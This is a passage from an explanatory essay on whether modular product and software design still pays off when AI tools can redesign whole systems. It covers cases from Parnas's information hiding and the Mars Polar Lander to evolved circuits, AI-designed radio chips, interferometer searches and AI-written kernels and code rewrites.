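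Pil and Cohen think that faster innovation can outweigh this disadvantage, especially if companies divide their products differently, so that one company's module doesn't fit another's product. Their argument is theoretical, and they measure neither effect. Imitation also matters more to the company than to the technology. If ten rivals copy a good module and each tries to improve it, the original maker loses its lead, but modular products as a group may catch up with integral ones sooner.

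### If redesigning the whole were as quick as redesigning a part

Much of the five-module design's early lead in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation comes from having several teams work at the same time. That advantage would shrink if one designer could revise a whole product as quickly as a team revises a module, as AI tools have begun to do with entire programs. A designer who tested changes to the whole design ten times as fast would reach 0.685 in the time the five teams took to reach 0.680.

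The instability with too many modules comes less from parallel work than from judging each change by its effect on one module. Ethiraj and Levinthal also ran a version in which only one module changed per period, and found similar results, though everything happened more slowly. A single designer, human or AI, who judged changes one module at a time would have the same problem, and could avoid it by testing the whole product before accepting a change.

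The option argument also works without parallel teams, but it depends on the cost of each attempt. If redesigning the whole product cost no more than redesigning one of its j parts, a designer could try j whole designs for the cost of trying each part once. The table compares the expected gains under the same assumptions as the √j formula.

| Number of parts | Try each part once and keep the improvements | Try that many whole designs and keep the best | Whole designs needed to match the modular gain |
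|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80σ | 1.05σ | 3 |
| 25 | 1.99σ | 1.97σ | 27 |
| 100 | 3.99σ | 2.51σ | about 18,000 |

Trying whole designs is better when a product has fewer than about 24 parts. With more parts, the modular approach is better even though whole designs have become so easy to try, because the best of many random designs improves very slowly as more are tried. A designer who can choose the best version of each part separately doesn't need to find them all in a single design.

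McNerney and colleagues' model gives even less support to the idea that speed alone would help integral designs. In the model, an attempt that changes four components already takes no longer than one that changes a single component. A thousand times as many attempts would cut the cost to a thousandth if each attempt changes one component (d = 1), but only to about a sixth if each changes four (d = 4).

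Better guesses would help an integral design. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than random trials by drawing on science, engineering and past designs. The architect of the two-chip laptop knew how the chips interacted and so needed no trials. If an AI design tool could predict interactions this well across a whole product, its chance of finding an improvement need not fall so steeply with the number of parts that have to change together. A tool that only generated and tested random designs faster would improve a modular product more than an integral one.

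## Does modularity help people understand, test and replace parts?

Rapid redesign is useful only if someone can tell whether each new version works and is safe. Modules are supposed to make this easier by letting a reviewer examine one part at a time and test or replace it without redoing the rest. If they do, a modular product may be worth some extra weight or lost speed.

### Information hiding

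The best-known explanation of how modules help people understand a system comes from software. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing the same small program. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line of text to the end, so "red fox runs" also gives "fox runs red" and "runs red fox". It then prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

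The first division has separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing, and a fifth module that runs them in order. Each step works on tables that earlier steps left in memory, so everyone who writes a module has to know how those tables are laid out. In the second division, each module hides a decision that might change later. One module stores the lines, and the others can access the text only through a few functions, such as one that returns a given character of a given word. Only the person who writes the storage module needs to know how it stores the lines.

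| Change to the program | Modules affected, one module per step | Modules affected, one module per hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| New input format | 1 | 1 |
| Not keeping every line in memory | All | 1 |
| Packing the characters differently | All | 1 |
| Storing the rotations in full instead of an index to them | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting on demand instead of all at once | At least 2 | 1 |

Hiding decisions should help readers for the same reason. In the first division, nobody can fully understand the printing module without knowing something about reading, rotating and sorting, because the tables make sense only if you know how those modules work. In the second, a reader needs only a list of functions and what they return. Parnas calls this a "subjective judgment" and didn't test any readers. The program is also so small that a good programmer could write it in a week or two.

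Parnas expected most programmers to choose the first division, which has small modules and well-defined interfaces. A design can therefore be called modular when its boundaries hide nothing useful. Even Parnas's own rotating module revealed too much. Its interface fixed the order of the rotations, which ruled out a version that produced them already sorted, and Parnas counted this as a design error.

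The second division can run much more slowly, because its modules constantly call each other. To avoid this, Parnas proposed a tool that would copy a module's code directly into the places that use it. The module boundaries might then disappear from the finished program, and the two divisions could even produce identical running code. The modular description would still help readers, but it wouldn't help anyone test or replace a module in the finished program.

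### Proving something about the whole from its parts

A good interface can also let a reviewer prove that a product works without looking inside its parts. Suppose a portable pump has to deliver at least 5 litres a minute for two hours. It has two modules, and the designers of each make a promise:

- **Battery:** for two hours after charging, the voltage stays between 11 and 13 volts, as long as the current has never exceeded 10 amps.
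- **Pump:** the flow is at least 5 litres a minute and the current is at most 8 amps, as long as the voltage has never left the range from 11 to 13 volts.

This looks circular because each promise depends on the other, but the reviewer can resolve it by considering which could fail first. Both conditions hold when someone switches the pump on. The voltage can't leave its range until after the current has exceeded 10 amps, and the current can't exceed even 8 amps until after the voltage has left its range. Neither can happen first, so neither happens during the two hours, and the pump delivers its 5 litres a minute. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

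The proof doesn't depend on the battery's chemistry or the pump's shape, so it covers any battery and pump that meet the specifications. In a larger product with ten modules and three approved versions of each, 30 module tests can therefore replace tests of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different products.

But suppose the battery's designers tested it only at room temperature, and its voltage drops below 11 volts when it is hotter than 45°C. The pump gives off 20 watts of heat, and the sealed case warms by 1.5°C for each watt. In a room at 25°C, the inside of the case reaches 55°C and the voltage falls out of range. The reviewer reasoned correctly from the battery's specification, which every bench test had confirmed, but the specification was false at that temperature.

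To repair the proof, the designers could guarantee the battery only up to 45°C, limit the pump's heat to 20 watts and choose a case that warms by only 1°C per watt. The proof then involves three parts instead of two and holds only in rooms no hotter than 25°C. Other omissions can also invalidate it. If the pump's 8 amps is an average over each second, the pump might draw 30 amps for a few milliseconds as it starts. The pump's vibration might also loosen the battery's contacts, and neither part's guarantee covers vibration.

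Machines have many side effects of this kind. Whitney writes that mechanical designers often spend more time anticipating side effects than making the main functions work. They worry most about slow-acting ones such as fatigue, cracks and corrosion, where a detail too small to model or even detect can determine when a part fails. A proof about a machine is therefore much less reassuring than a similar proof about the logic of a chip.

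### The Mars Polar Lander

An omission like these probably destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, so that the software could turn off the descent engines. Tests on similar hardware showed that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, while the lander was still on its parachute. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* states that the software accepted a signal as a touchdown if it lasted for two readings in a row. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, the engines would have stopped at an altitude of 40 metres, when the software began to use the sensor data. The lander would have hit the ground at 22 metres per second. No flight data confirm this, so investigators couldn't rule out other causes.

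In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson uses the loss as an example of a component interaction accident, in which every part meets its requirements but their interaction causes harm. The legs normally produced false signals, and the software engineers had been told that such signals meant the lander had touched down. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented the loss, because neither had failed.

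Dr. Dobb's gives a slightly different account, in which the software was supposed to ignore the false signals but the requirement didn't describe them. If so, it is debatable whether the software met its specification. Either way, a reviewer who tested the legs and the software separately against their written requirements could easily have passed both.

A test of the whole lander might have exposed the problem. Engineers ran one, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, so the false signals didn't appear. Nobody repeated the test with the correct wiring.

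### Substitution as a check

Reviewers can look for requirements missing from an interface by replacing a part with one that someone else designed to the same interface. If the interface lists everything that matters, the product should still meet its specification. If its behaviour changes in some important way, either one of the parts doesn't meet the interface's requirements or the rest of the product relies on something the interface leaves out. For example, if the portable pump stops overheating its battery when a cooler-running pump replaces the original, the interface should cover heat.

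The replacement should come from a different designer, because one designer, human or AI, may rely on the same unstated assumption in both versions. Even then, one successful swap is weak evidence that the part has no hidden dependencies. If one in five designs differs in the way that would expose a hidden dependency, one swap has a 20% chance of finding it, and ten swaps have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if the designs are independent. Engineers often learn from the same textbooks and buy from the same suppliers, so the true chance for ten swaps is probably lower.

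Substitution is much less useful in an integral product. In the motorcycle that uses its engine casing as a frame, replacing the frame means replacing the casing too. If the product's behaviour then changed, the reviewer couldn't easily tell which function was responsible. Whitney adds that replacing one part of an integral system means building and testing another whole system, in case the new part interacts unexpectedly with the old ones. In the ideal modular system, engineers test only the modules and simulate the rest, so the work of checking grows roughly in proportion to the number of modules.

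Few real products reach that ideal. Whitney mentions that Dell tested every finished computer, even though desktop computers are among the most modular products people buy. The tests were mainly meant to catch faulty modules, but Whitney notes that software errors would be distinctly integral problems. Modules can make whole-product tests rarer or simpler without making them unnecessary.

### Evidence from a software firm

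In *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, Sturtevant (2013) measured the effects of breakdowns in modularity across eight successive releases of a commercial C++ program, which grew from about 5.6 million lines to 7.2 million. Sturtevant used a DSM to record which files depended on which, then traced indirect dependencies. For example, if file A uses B and B uses C, a change to C may affect A.

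Peripheral files have few dependencies, direct or indirect, in either direction. Core files depend on many others, and many others depend on them. The core grew from 35% of the files in the first release to 49% in the eighth. Sturtevant compared the core with the rest of the program on three outcomes.

| Predicted outcome | Data | Least core involvement | Most core involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
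| Bug fixes per release in a typical file with simple functions | 94,364 observations of files | 0.059 (peripheral) | 0.200 (core) |
| Lines a typical developer adds or deletes per release | 478 observations of 178 developers | 5,359 (no core work) | 3,594 (only core work) |
| Chance that a developer leaves the firm | 108 developers | 2% (no core work) | 31% (only core work) |

The result for bugs is based on the most data. Core files needed 3.4 times as many fixes as peripheral ones, even after Sturtevant adjusted for their length, age, other recent changes and the number of paths through their functions. But core files may do harder jobs, or customers may use them more and so find more of their bugs.

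Sturtevant measured productivity in lines of code and compared each developer's output with the same person's output in other releases, so the result can't simply reflect more skilled people working in one area. The thesis's headline figure is a 50% drop, but the model that combines new features with bug fixes gives 33%, and separate models for features and for bug fixes give 43% and 44%. These figures don't account for developers in the core having more bugs to fix, which takes longer per line than writing features, so Sturtevant expects the real loss to be larger. However, lines of code are a crude measure of output, because a careful change to difficult code can be short.

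The turnover result is the least certain because only 17 of the 108 developers left. The 95% confidence interval for the 31% figure runs from 15% to 51%. Sturtevant acknowledges that the best developers may both work in the core and receive the best offers from other firms.

All three results are correlations within one company's program. Sturtevant didn't follow the same code before and after someone made it more modular, so untangling the core might reduce its bugs by much less than two-thirds. The study also measures how hard it is to change code, which is only indirect evidence of how well a reviewer could find hazards in it. The research group that developed these complexity measures later founded Silverthread, which helps customers deal with such problems, so the group has a commercial interest in the answer. However, Sosa, Mihm and Browning (2013) independently linked software quality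 to loops of dependencies in open-source projects.

### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Experiments show that people can struggle to understand AI-written code, but they don't yet show how much modularity helps. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) tested 35 students, academics and developers on code they had written themselves and code they had generated by prompting an AI. On average, they completed the comprehension task 20% faster with their own code and found 11% more of the mutations (small, deliberate changes to a program). Participants who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

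Simple code isn't necessarily safe either. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared human code with code from three AI systems, all much less capable than those of late 2026. The AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. The human code was structurally more complex and had more maintainability problems.

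Neither study varied how modular the code was. To test the effect of modularity directly, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same program, divided in one of Parnas's two ways for the first group and in the other way for the second, and count the planted faults each group found. Some of the faults would have to involve several modules, because a division that makes faults inside a module easier to find might make these harder to find.

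### Does modularity reduce complexity or move it?

Sinha and colleagues argue that dividing a system into modules only redistributes its complexity. They calculate total complexity as

C = C₁ + C₂ × C₃

C₁ is the sum of the complexities of the parts, and C₂ is the sum for the connections. C₃ reflects how the connections are arranged and equals the sum of the DSM's singular values divided by the number of parts. Integrative complexity is the total minus the complexity of each module considered alone, so it measures the complexity left for whoever assembles the modules.

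Their example has ten parts, each with a complexity of 1, and connections with a complexity of 0.1 each. The parts form two groups of five, with five connections inside each group and two between them. The total is 11.49. The groups have complexities of 5.56 and 5.58, which leaves an integrative complexity of 0.35. The same formula gives the results for two other ways of dividing the system:

| Division | Most complex module | Integrative complexity | Total |
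|---|---|---|---|
| One module of ten parts | 11.49 | 0 | 11.49 |
| Two modules of five parts | 5.58 | 0.35 | 11.49 |
| Ten modules of one part | 1.00 | 1.49 | 11.49 |

Sinha and colleagues propose low integrative complexity as a sign of modularity. But the table shows that a designer can reduce it to zero by calling the whole product one module, so it is a sensible target only if something else limits the size of the modules. The choice of boundaries does matter, since the share of the connections' complexity left for integration ranged from 11% to 32% among several ways of dividing a 149-part train undercarriage.

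Their objection is correct when someone draws new boundaries around an existing design, but not when the designer also changes the connections. In Parnas's second division, the other modules no longer depended on the layout of the tables, and a decoupled joint in Ulrich's trailer lets a designer change the bed without changing the box. Redistribution can also help by itself, because a person who can't understand ten parts at once may be able to understand five.

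Reviewers may overlook the complexity between modules, which Sinha and colleagues describe as hidden from anyone who looks only at the modules. Sturtevant similarly points out that core files can look well written on their own even when they belong to a long loop of dependencies.

### Finding hazards and containing them

A review of individual modules and their interfaces is good at finding some hazards and poor at finding others.

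| Hazard | Would a modular review find it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A part breaks its own promise | Usually, by testing the part | A pump draws 12 amps instead of 8 |
| Two promises don't fit together | Usually, by comparing them | A pump needs 12 amps and the battery can supply 10 |
| An interface omits a side effect | Only if a test happens to include it | The pump overheats the battery |
| A requirement is wrong or vague | Often not, because the part can still pass its tests | The lander's software treats a false signal as a touchdown |
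| A broken part interferes with something it shouldn't affect | Only if someone considers where the pieces could go | Debris blocks a reactor's coolant |

The last example is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off inside the reactor and stopped coolant from reaching the core. Engineers specifying what the zirconium was meant to do would have had little reason to mention the coolant.

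Modularity may still limit the damage from a hazard that reviewers miss. Piccolo, Lehmann and Maier (2020), in *Modularity, Robustness, and Change Propagation*, simulated 2,100 networks of 100 parts that differed in modularity but had the same number of connections. A disturbance took up to 187% longer to spread through the most modular networks than through the least modular ones, which would give people more time to notice and stop it. But the most modular networks broke apart more easily when parts failed, because few parts join one module to another. Their robustness was about 7% lower when parts failed at random and 24% lower when the best-connected parts failed first. Reviewers of a modular product should therefore pay particular attention to the parts that join modules.

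Air traffic control works similarly. Dulac and colleagues attribute its safety to deliberate decoupling. The system divides the airspace into sectors, strictly controls how aircraft pass between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. They think simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals as tightly coupled ones, though often with less functionality or efficiency. In air traffic control, decoupling reduces capacity. Leveson points out that the same airspace could handle more traffic if aircraft flew closer together.

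## What do AI design tools produce when nothing requires modules?

Engineers limit the interactions between parts partly because they couldn't otherwise predict how the whole product will behave. A program that generates designs, tests them and keeps the best doesn't need to limit them. Unless its users reward modules in the scoring or supply them as parts, it will produce modules only if they improve the score.

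### Thompson's evolved circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved directly on a reconfigurable chip. The chip's cells perform simple logical operations, and 1,800 bits of settings determined what each cell in a 10 × 10 corner did and which of its four neighbours it took input from.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 100,000 nanoseconds, so the search had to find a way for fast cells to measure a much slower signal.

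Thompson started with 50 random settings for the chip. A computer loaded each one, played the chip ten half-second tones at two frequencies, and scored the setting by how much the chip's average output differed between them. The best setting passed unchanged into the next generation, and the computer made the other 49 by combining and mutating settings, favouring those with high scores. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The experiment took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on the five-second tests.

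To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze their outputs one at a time and kept each one frozen if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells had to stay active, and several of those had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of them severely disrupted the circuit even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic fields. A design structure matrix based on the circuit's wiring would have missed these interactions.

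The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly within 5°C of 31°C, the range in which the chip had stayed during the experiment, but made brief errors at 23.5°C and 43°C. When Thompson moved the final population to another region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. A different member of the population was almost perfect there, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. Thompson thought the circuit might fail on a second chip of the same model, but he didn't test one in this experiment.

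### Why free search uses coupling

Thompson describes conventional design as breaking a system into parts that people can understand individually, restricting how the parts interact, and repeating this at higher levels. A search that scores only the finished circuit does not need these restrictions. It keeps any change that raises the score, regardless of which parts the change connects.

Suppose a product has 100 parts, which an engineer would group into ten modules of ten. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of parts, only 450 lie inside a module, so 91% of the possible interactions cross a boundary. Useful interactions are more common between parts that do related work, but some of the 4,500 that cross a boundary will probably help too. A search without boundaries can use the helpful ones that an engineer gives up by keeping the modules separate.

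Modules can still emerge if they improve the score, as they did in the simulated networks that evolved under a penalty for connections. Thompson's scoring had no such penalty, and the lack of modules did not surprise him.

The same freedom lets a search exploit anything its tests leave out. Thompson planned to fix this by scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a trick that worked on only one chip would lower the score. This could make a circuit reliable without making it modular. Some newer designs found by search seem robust. The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that the devices it describes keep performing well despite small variations in manufacturing.

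### Radio chips made of pixels

Radio chips contain metal shapes that combine, split, filter and match signals. Designers usually start from a template, a known arrangement of inductors, capacitors and transmission lines, and adjust its dimensions. In inverse design, they instead specify the behaviour they want, and a program searches for a shape. The program divides the available area into a grid and decides whether to fill each square, or pixel, with metal.

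A December 2024 paper in *Nature Communications* by a team from Princeton and IIT Madras drew wide attention to this approach. According to The Engineer, the team's chips combine standard circuits with AI-designed antennas, resonators and signal splitters, and the AI takes minutes to generate complex structures that can take conventional algorithms weeks.

Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026), in *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner*, show how a learned simulator makes such a search practical. A Doherty amplifier contains two smaller amplifiers, one of which helps only when the signal is strong. The network that combines their outputs is normally a chain of sections, with separate ones for jobs such as matching the transistors and adjusting the timing. Zhou and colleagues replaced the whole chain with one pattern on a 15 × 15 grid, which allows 2²²⁵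 possible patterns:

1. They calculated from simulations of the transistors how the combiner had to behave at its connections, or ports.
2. They simulated 77,000 random patterns. Each took about 24 seconds, and running four at a time took 129 hours in total.
3. They trained a neural network on the results to predict how any pattern would behave.
4. A genetic algorithm bred 4,000 patterns for up to 240 generations, using the network's predictions as scores.
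5. They checked the chosen patterns in the full simulator and built two amplifiers.

Step 4 can involve 960,000 evaluations, which would have taken the full simulator about 67 days on the same computer. The neural network can evaluate thousands of patterns in a second. Once trained, it can also be reused for other targets on the same grid.

The neural network's predictions still need checking, because a network that mostly interpolates between its training examples can miss abrupt changes. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) shows a layout in which adding one metal pixel substantially changes how much signal passes through. To catch such changes, its method runs the real simulator several times while an AI generates a layout, and uses the results to correct it. The pixel example also shows how integral these shapes can be, because a small local change can alter the behaviour of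 the whole.

### How well the pixel designs perform

The Princeton group had measured a pixel design before the 2024 paper. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) reports an amplifier that worked from 30 to 94 GHz with an efficiency of 16% to 24.7%. That is a very wide frequency range for one amplifier, but the figures don't show how much of it came from the pixels.

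Zhou and colleagues give a more useful comparison by listing their two amplifiers beside 11 earlier ones. The table shows some of the closest rivals. Efficiency here is the share of the transistors' supply power that becomes radio output, and 9 decibels below peak is about an eighth of full power.

| Amplifier | Frequency | Efficiency at peak power | Efficiency at reduced power |
|---|---|---|---|
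| Pixel combiner, first version | 2.75 GHz | 74% | 55% at 9 dB below peak |
| Pixel combiner, second version | 2.75 GHz | 76% | 52% at 9 dB below peak |
| Two-way Doherty, 2016 | 1.95 GHz | 68% | 52% at 9 dB below peak |
| Two-way Doherty with harmonic injection, 2022 | 1.80 GHz | about 68% | about 64% at 9 dB below peak |
| Three-way Doherty, 2022 | 2.14 GHz | 69% | 55% at 10 dB below peak |

The 2016 amplifier is the closest match, because its designers derived the combiner's target in a similar way and it is almost the same size relative to its wavelength. The pixel versions are six to eight percentage points more efficient at full power, but at most three points more efficient at one-eighth power. However, the frequencies differ, and the 2022 amplifier with harmonic injection beats both pixel versions at reduced power. These results show that pixel designs are competitive, but not that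 human-designed networks are far from the best possible.

The strongest claims come from the University of Southern California. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student there, extended the pixels to as many as seven layers of metal. The program starts from a familiar shape such as a spiral, flips pixels at random and keeps each change that improves the design's performance in a full simulation. It uses no neural network, because Chenna calculated that generating the training data would take decades. A commercial factory has made the chips, and one group of amplifiers exceeded 30% efficiency. Gruet writes that the chips are smaller and perform better than conventional ones, but gives no figures for the conventional chips.

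Like the trailer's tyre, each of these patterns is integral inside but can still be a module in something larger. Zhou and colleagues' two amplifiers differ only in their combiners, which look quite different but meet the same targets at their ports, so an engineer could swap one for the other without knowing how either works. The AI merged the sections inside the combiner but kept the combiner itself as a separate part of the amplifier.

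### Can anyone explain the pixel designs?

Kaushik Sengupta, who led the Princeton research, told The Engineer, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He also warned that the AI produces faulty arrangements that human designers still have to correct. Hossein Hashemi, Chenna's supervisor, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, told Gruet he couldn't explain why the computer's designs were better than his own.

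Even so, in 2025 a US semiconductor consortium announced a grant of nearly $10 million for a Princeton-led team to automate radio-chip design, according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*.

Sengupta has since helped to show that the designs can be partly understood. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave pixel layouts as text to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which could not use a calculator, code or a simulator. The model had to group the pixels into familiar elements, such as inductors and capacitors, and predict how the resulting circuit would behave.

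It traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, except that it missed one isolated pixel. For eight layouts from a genetic algorithm, its average prediction error was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for guessing the same standard value at every frequency. But it placed features at frequencies about 16% too low, and identified the frequency the layout was designed for in only three of the eight.

Zhou and Sengupta then gave the model seven designs that had failed their specifications. It could change at most 12 pixels and run five simulations per design. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. In one design, it found a metal plate connected only to ground and reconnected it to the signal path by changing two pixels. It predicted that this would reduce the loss from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulated loss was 0.46.

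The success with repairs is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Zhou and Sengupta didn't check how well a simple search would do under the same limits. The predictions are better evidence of understanding, because the model also did well on random layouts, so it wasn't just recognising standard shapes.

The circuits that the model wrote down are modular descriptions of one piece of metal. They divide it into elements with separate functions, although the metal has no such boundaries. Most of the prediction error came from translating the shape into a circuit, not from the arithmetic that followed. A reviewer could use such a description to find likely faults, but would still need to simulate or measure the real shape.

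### Gravitational-wave detectors

Physicists have had more success explaining designs whose basic components they already understood. The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves, which slightly stretch and squeeze space, by comparing laser light in two perpendicular arms 4 km long. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better arrangements of the lasers and mirrors.

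Their program starts with a grid of cells, each containing a beamsplitter (a partly reflecting mirror that divides light) surrounded by four other mirrors. A 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, such as distances and how much light each mirror lets through. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so the program can change the layout just by adjusting these numbers. It ran thousands of searches, using about 1.5 million processor-hours, and found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO.

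Krenn and colleagues first optimised more than 50 of Voyager's own settings for each target, so the remaining gain should come from the layout rather than better tuning. This makes the comparison fairer than many between blended and conventional aircraft. For the aftermath of neutron-star collisions, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager, so it could detect events 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space about 69 times as large. For supernovae, sensitivity improved by a factor of 1.6 on average, enough to detect nearly four times as many.

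These gains exist only in simulation. The main search accounted for quantum noise and laser noise but not for thermal noise from the mirrors' coatings. When Krenn and colleagues simplified three designs and calculated this noise, it was unacceptably high in the ones with very short gaps between mirrors, so they optimised again with a minimum gap of 5 metres. They also had to test each design at 100 frequencies, because with fewer the program tended to find designs that were sensitive almost exclusively at the frequencies tested. Thompson's circuit had similarly adapted to the temperature at which it was tested.

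To explain the designs, the physicists analysed them after the program had removed components that made little difference. Nearly all the designs they examined send laser light into the far ends of the arms instead of splitting one beam at the corner. The beamsplitter at the corner can then both return light to the arms and shape the detector's response, jobs for which LIGO uses separate mirrors. This function sharing even makes the detector simpler in one respect, because operators have one less thing to keep aligned.

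In the supernova design, the physicists found a new version of an optical spring, in which the pressure of light makes a mirror behave as if it were on a spring. It amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. The neutron-star design was the least intuitive of the three, and the physicists gave up half its sensitivity to make it simpler. If that loss applied equally at all the target frequencies, the detector would cover only an eighth as much space. That is a large loss, though it comes from simplifying the design rather than making it modular.

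These detectors were easier to explain partly because mirrors and lasers each have a known function, so the physicists could remove one and see what changed. A single metal pixel has no function of its own. A designer who expects people to study the result could therefore let a program connect the parts freely but restrict it to parts people understand.

### Gains inside fixed boundaries

AI has also improved designs without changing how they connect to anything else. In 2025, Google introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly revise a program and an automatic test scores the results. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists hardware circuits and matrix-multiplication kernels among AlphaEvolve's applications. A kernel here is a small program that does one heavy calculation on a processor.

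In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve compiles and runs each new version of a program, and only high-scoring versions that give correct answers return to the pool for further revision. The people who set up the search define what counts as correct, so the rest of the software can keep using the module in the same way no matter how strange its internal code becomes.

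Later systems have produced substantial gains this way. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes Meta's system for writing kernels. In one case study, the new kernel was no slower than the old code at any tested size, and was usually 1.2 to 2 times as fast. The system sped up this module by removing a boundary inside it. It merged a matrix multiplication with the step that rescales its results, so that the intermediate numbers could stay in fast memory on the chip.

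*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote kernels for attention, a central calculation in language models. The agent's kernels accept the same inputs as the existing one, so users can swap them in and time both on identical data. On Nvidia's Hopper processors, the new kernel was faster than Nvidia's own library in 111 of 145 cases and faster than FlashInfer, a rival library, in all 32 cases that FlashInfer supports. A slow, general kernel handled any case that the fast code didn't yet cover, so the answers stayed correct throughout.

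When progress stalled on a single kernel for Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, the agent wrote a family of specialised kernels and a separate program that chooses among them. Nobody had required this division, but it worked better than one kernel for everything. The best performance therefore doesn't always come from the most integral design, even though merging steps made Meta's kernel faster.

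Nvidia also applies AI to parts of its chips whose boundaries people have already drawn. It uses AI to arrange a chip's building blocks and to design arithmetic circuits. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* says the company must redesign 2,500 to 3,000 small reusable cells, such as logic gates, each time it adopts a new manufacturing process. These cells descend from the libraries that let chip designers of the 1980s ignore electrical details.

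A fixed boundary limits what such improvements can achieve. If a kernel takes 20% of a program's running time, making it 1.5 times as fast shortens the whole run by less than 7%. A faster kernel also can't reduce the time the program loses passing data between modules, because reducing that time may require changes on both sides of the boundary. But a change to one module is easy to check and reverse, so designers can improve many modules this way at little risk.

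### Which reasons for modularity remain

Of the reasons for modularity, AI most clearly weakens the need to divide work among teams. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's AI system, Claude, rewrote Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, in the programming language Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. Anthropic owns Bun as well as Claude, so it has an interest in the story, but outsiders can check some of it. In July, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's own coding tool, which suggested that the new version was already in wide use.

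Sumner's method still relied heavily on modules. At one stage, 64 copies of Claude were translating separate files at once. Early on, they disrupted each other by running commands that affected the whole project, so Sumner banned those commands and divided the copies into four groups, each with its own working version of the code. AI agents working in parallel therefore need some of the same separation as people do. Modules also shortened the wait between attempts. Sumner wrote in May that splitting the new code into dozens of packages made it compile faster, although the packages couldn't depend on each other in a circle, as some of the old code did.

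The rewrite also kept the old architecture, file by file, although it was a natural time to change it. Sumner wanted the team to be able to maintain the new code, and he wanted to compare each new file with the old one. At least in this case, the code's structure depended on people's need to understand it, even though an AI wrote all of it.

Review becomes a more important reason for modules as AI writes code faster. The change added more than a million lines, which would take one person about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read at 500 lines an hour. Sumner relied on an existing test suite with a million separate checks, and on at least two other copies of Claude to review each piece of code. These reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught some serious mistakes, including code that released memory while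 another part of the program was still using it. The tests worked for both versions because they checked Bun from the outside. Replacing the whole program would have been much riskier without a well-tested outer boundary.

Being able to rewrite software quickly also weakens the argument for keeping parts replaceable in case needs change, because a team that can soon replace everything has less need to predict which parts will change. Willison quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto as saying that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two.

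This applies much less to physical products. Copying new software costs almost nothing, but every new machine needs material and manufacturing. If a machine has ten equally expensive parts and one wears out, an owner who can replace only that part spends a tenth as much on parts as one who has to replace the whole machine. Even if an AI redesigns the machine for free, building the new one still means buying the other nine parts. Co-packaged optics have replaceable lasers for the same reason.

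Buying a part from several companies also requires agreed interfaces, but the part inside them can be large. A buyer could order an integral radio combiner from two companies if both met the same requirements at its ports. But if one company merges the combiner with the transistors and antenna, a rival has to supply all three together. Repair and supply therefore depend most on having interfaces around the parts that wear out or that several companies make. Review may need smaller modules, because testing a large part only from the outside can miss faults.

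## How can an AI design tool be made to produce modular designs, and at what cost?

An AI design tool that optimizes only for performance won't add interfaces to make testing or repair easier, so the people who set it up have to build in that requirement. They can give each subsystem its own generator, restrict the tool to standard parts, penalize connections, or have the tool write the design in modules and merge them afterwards.

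### A generator for each subsystem

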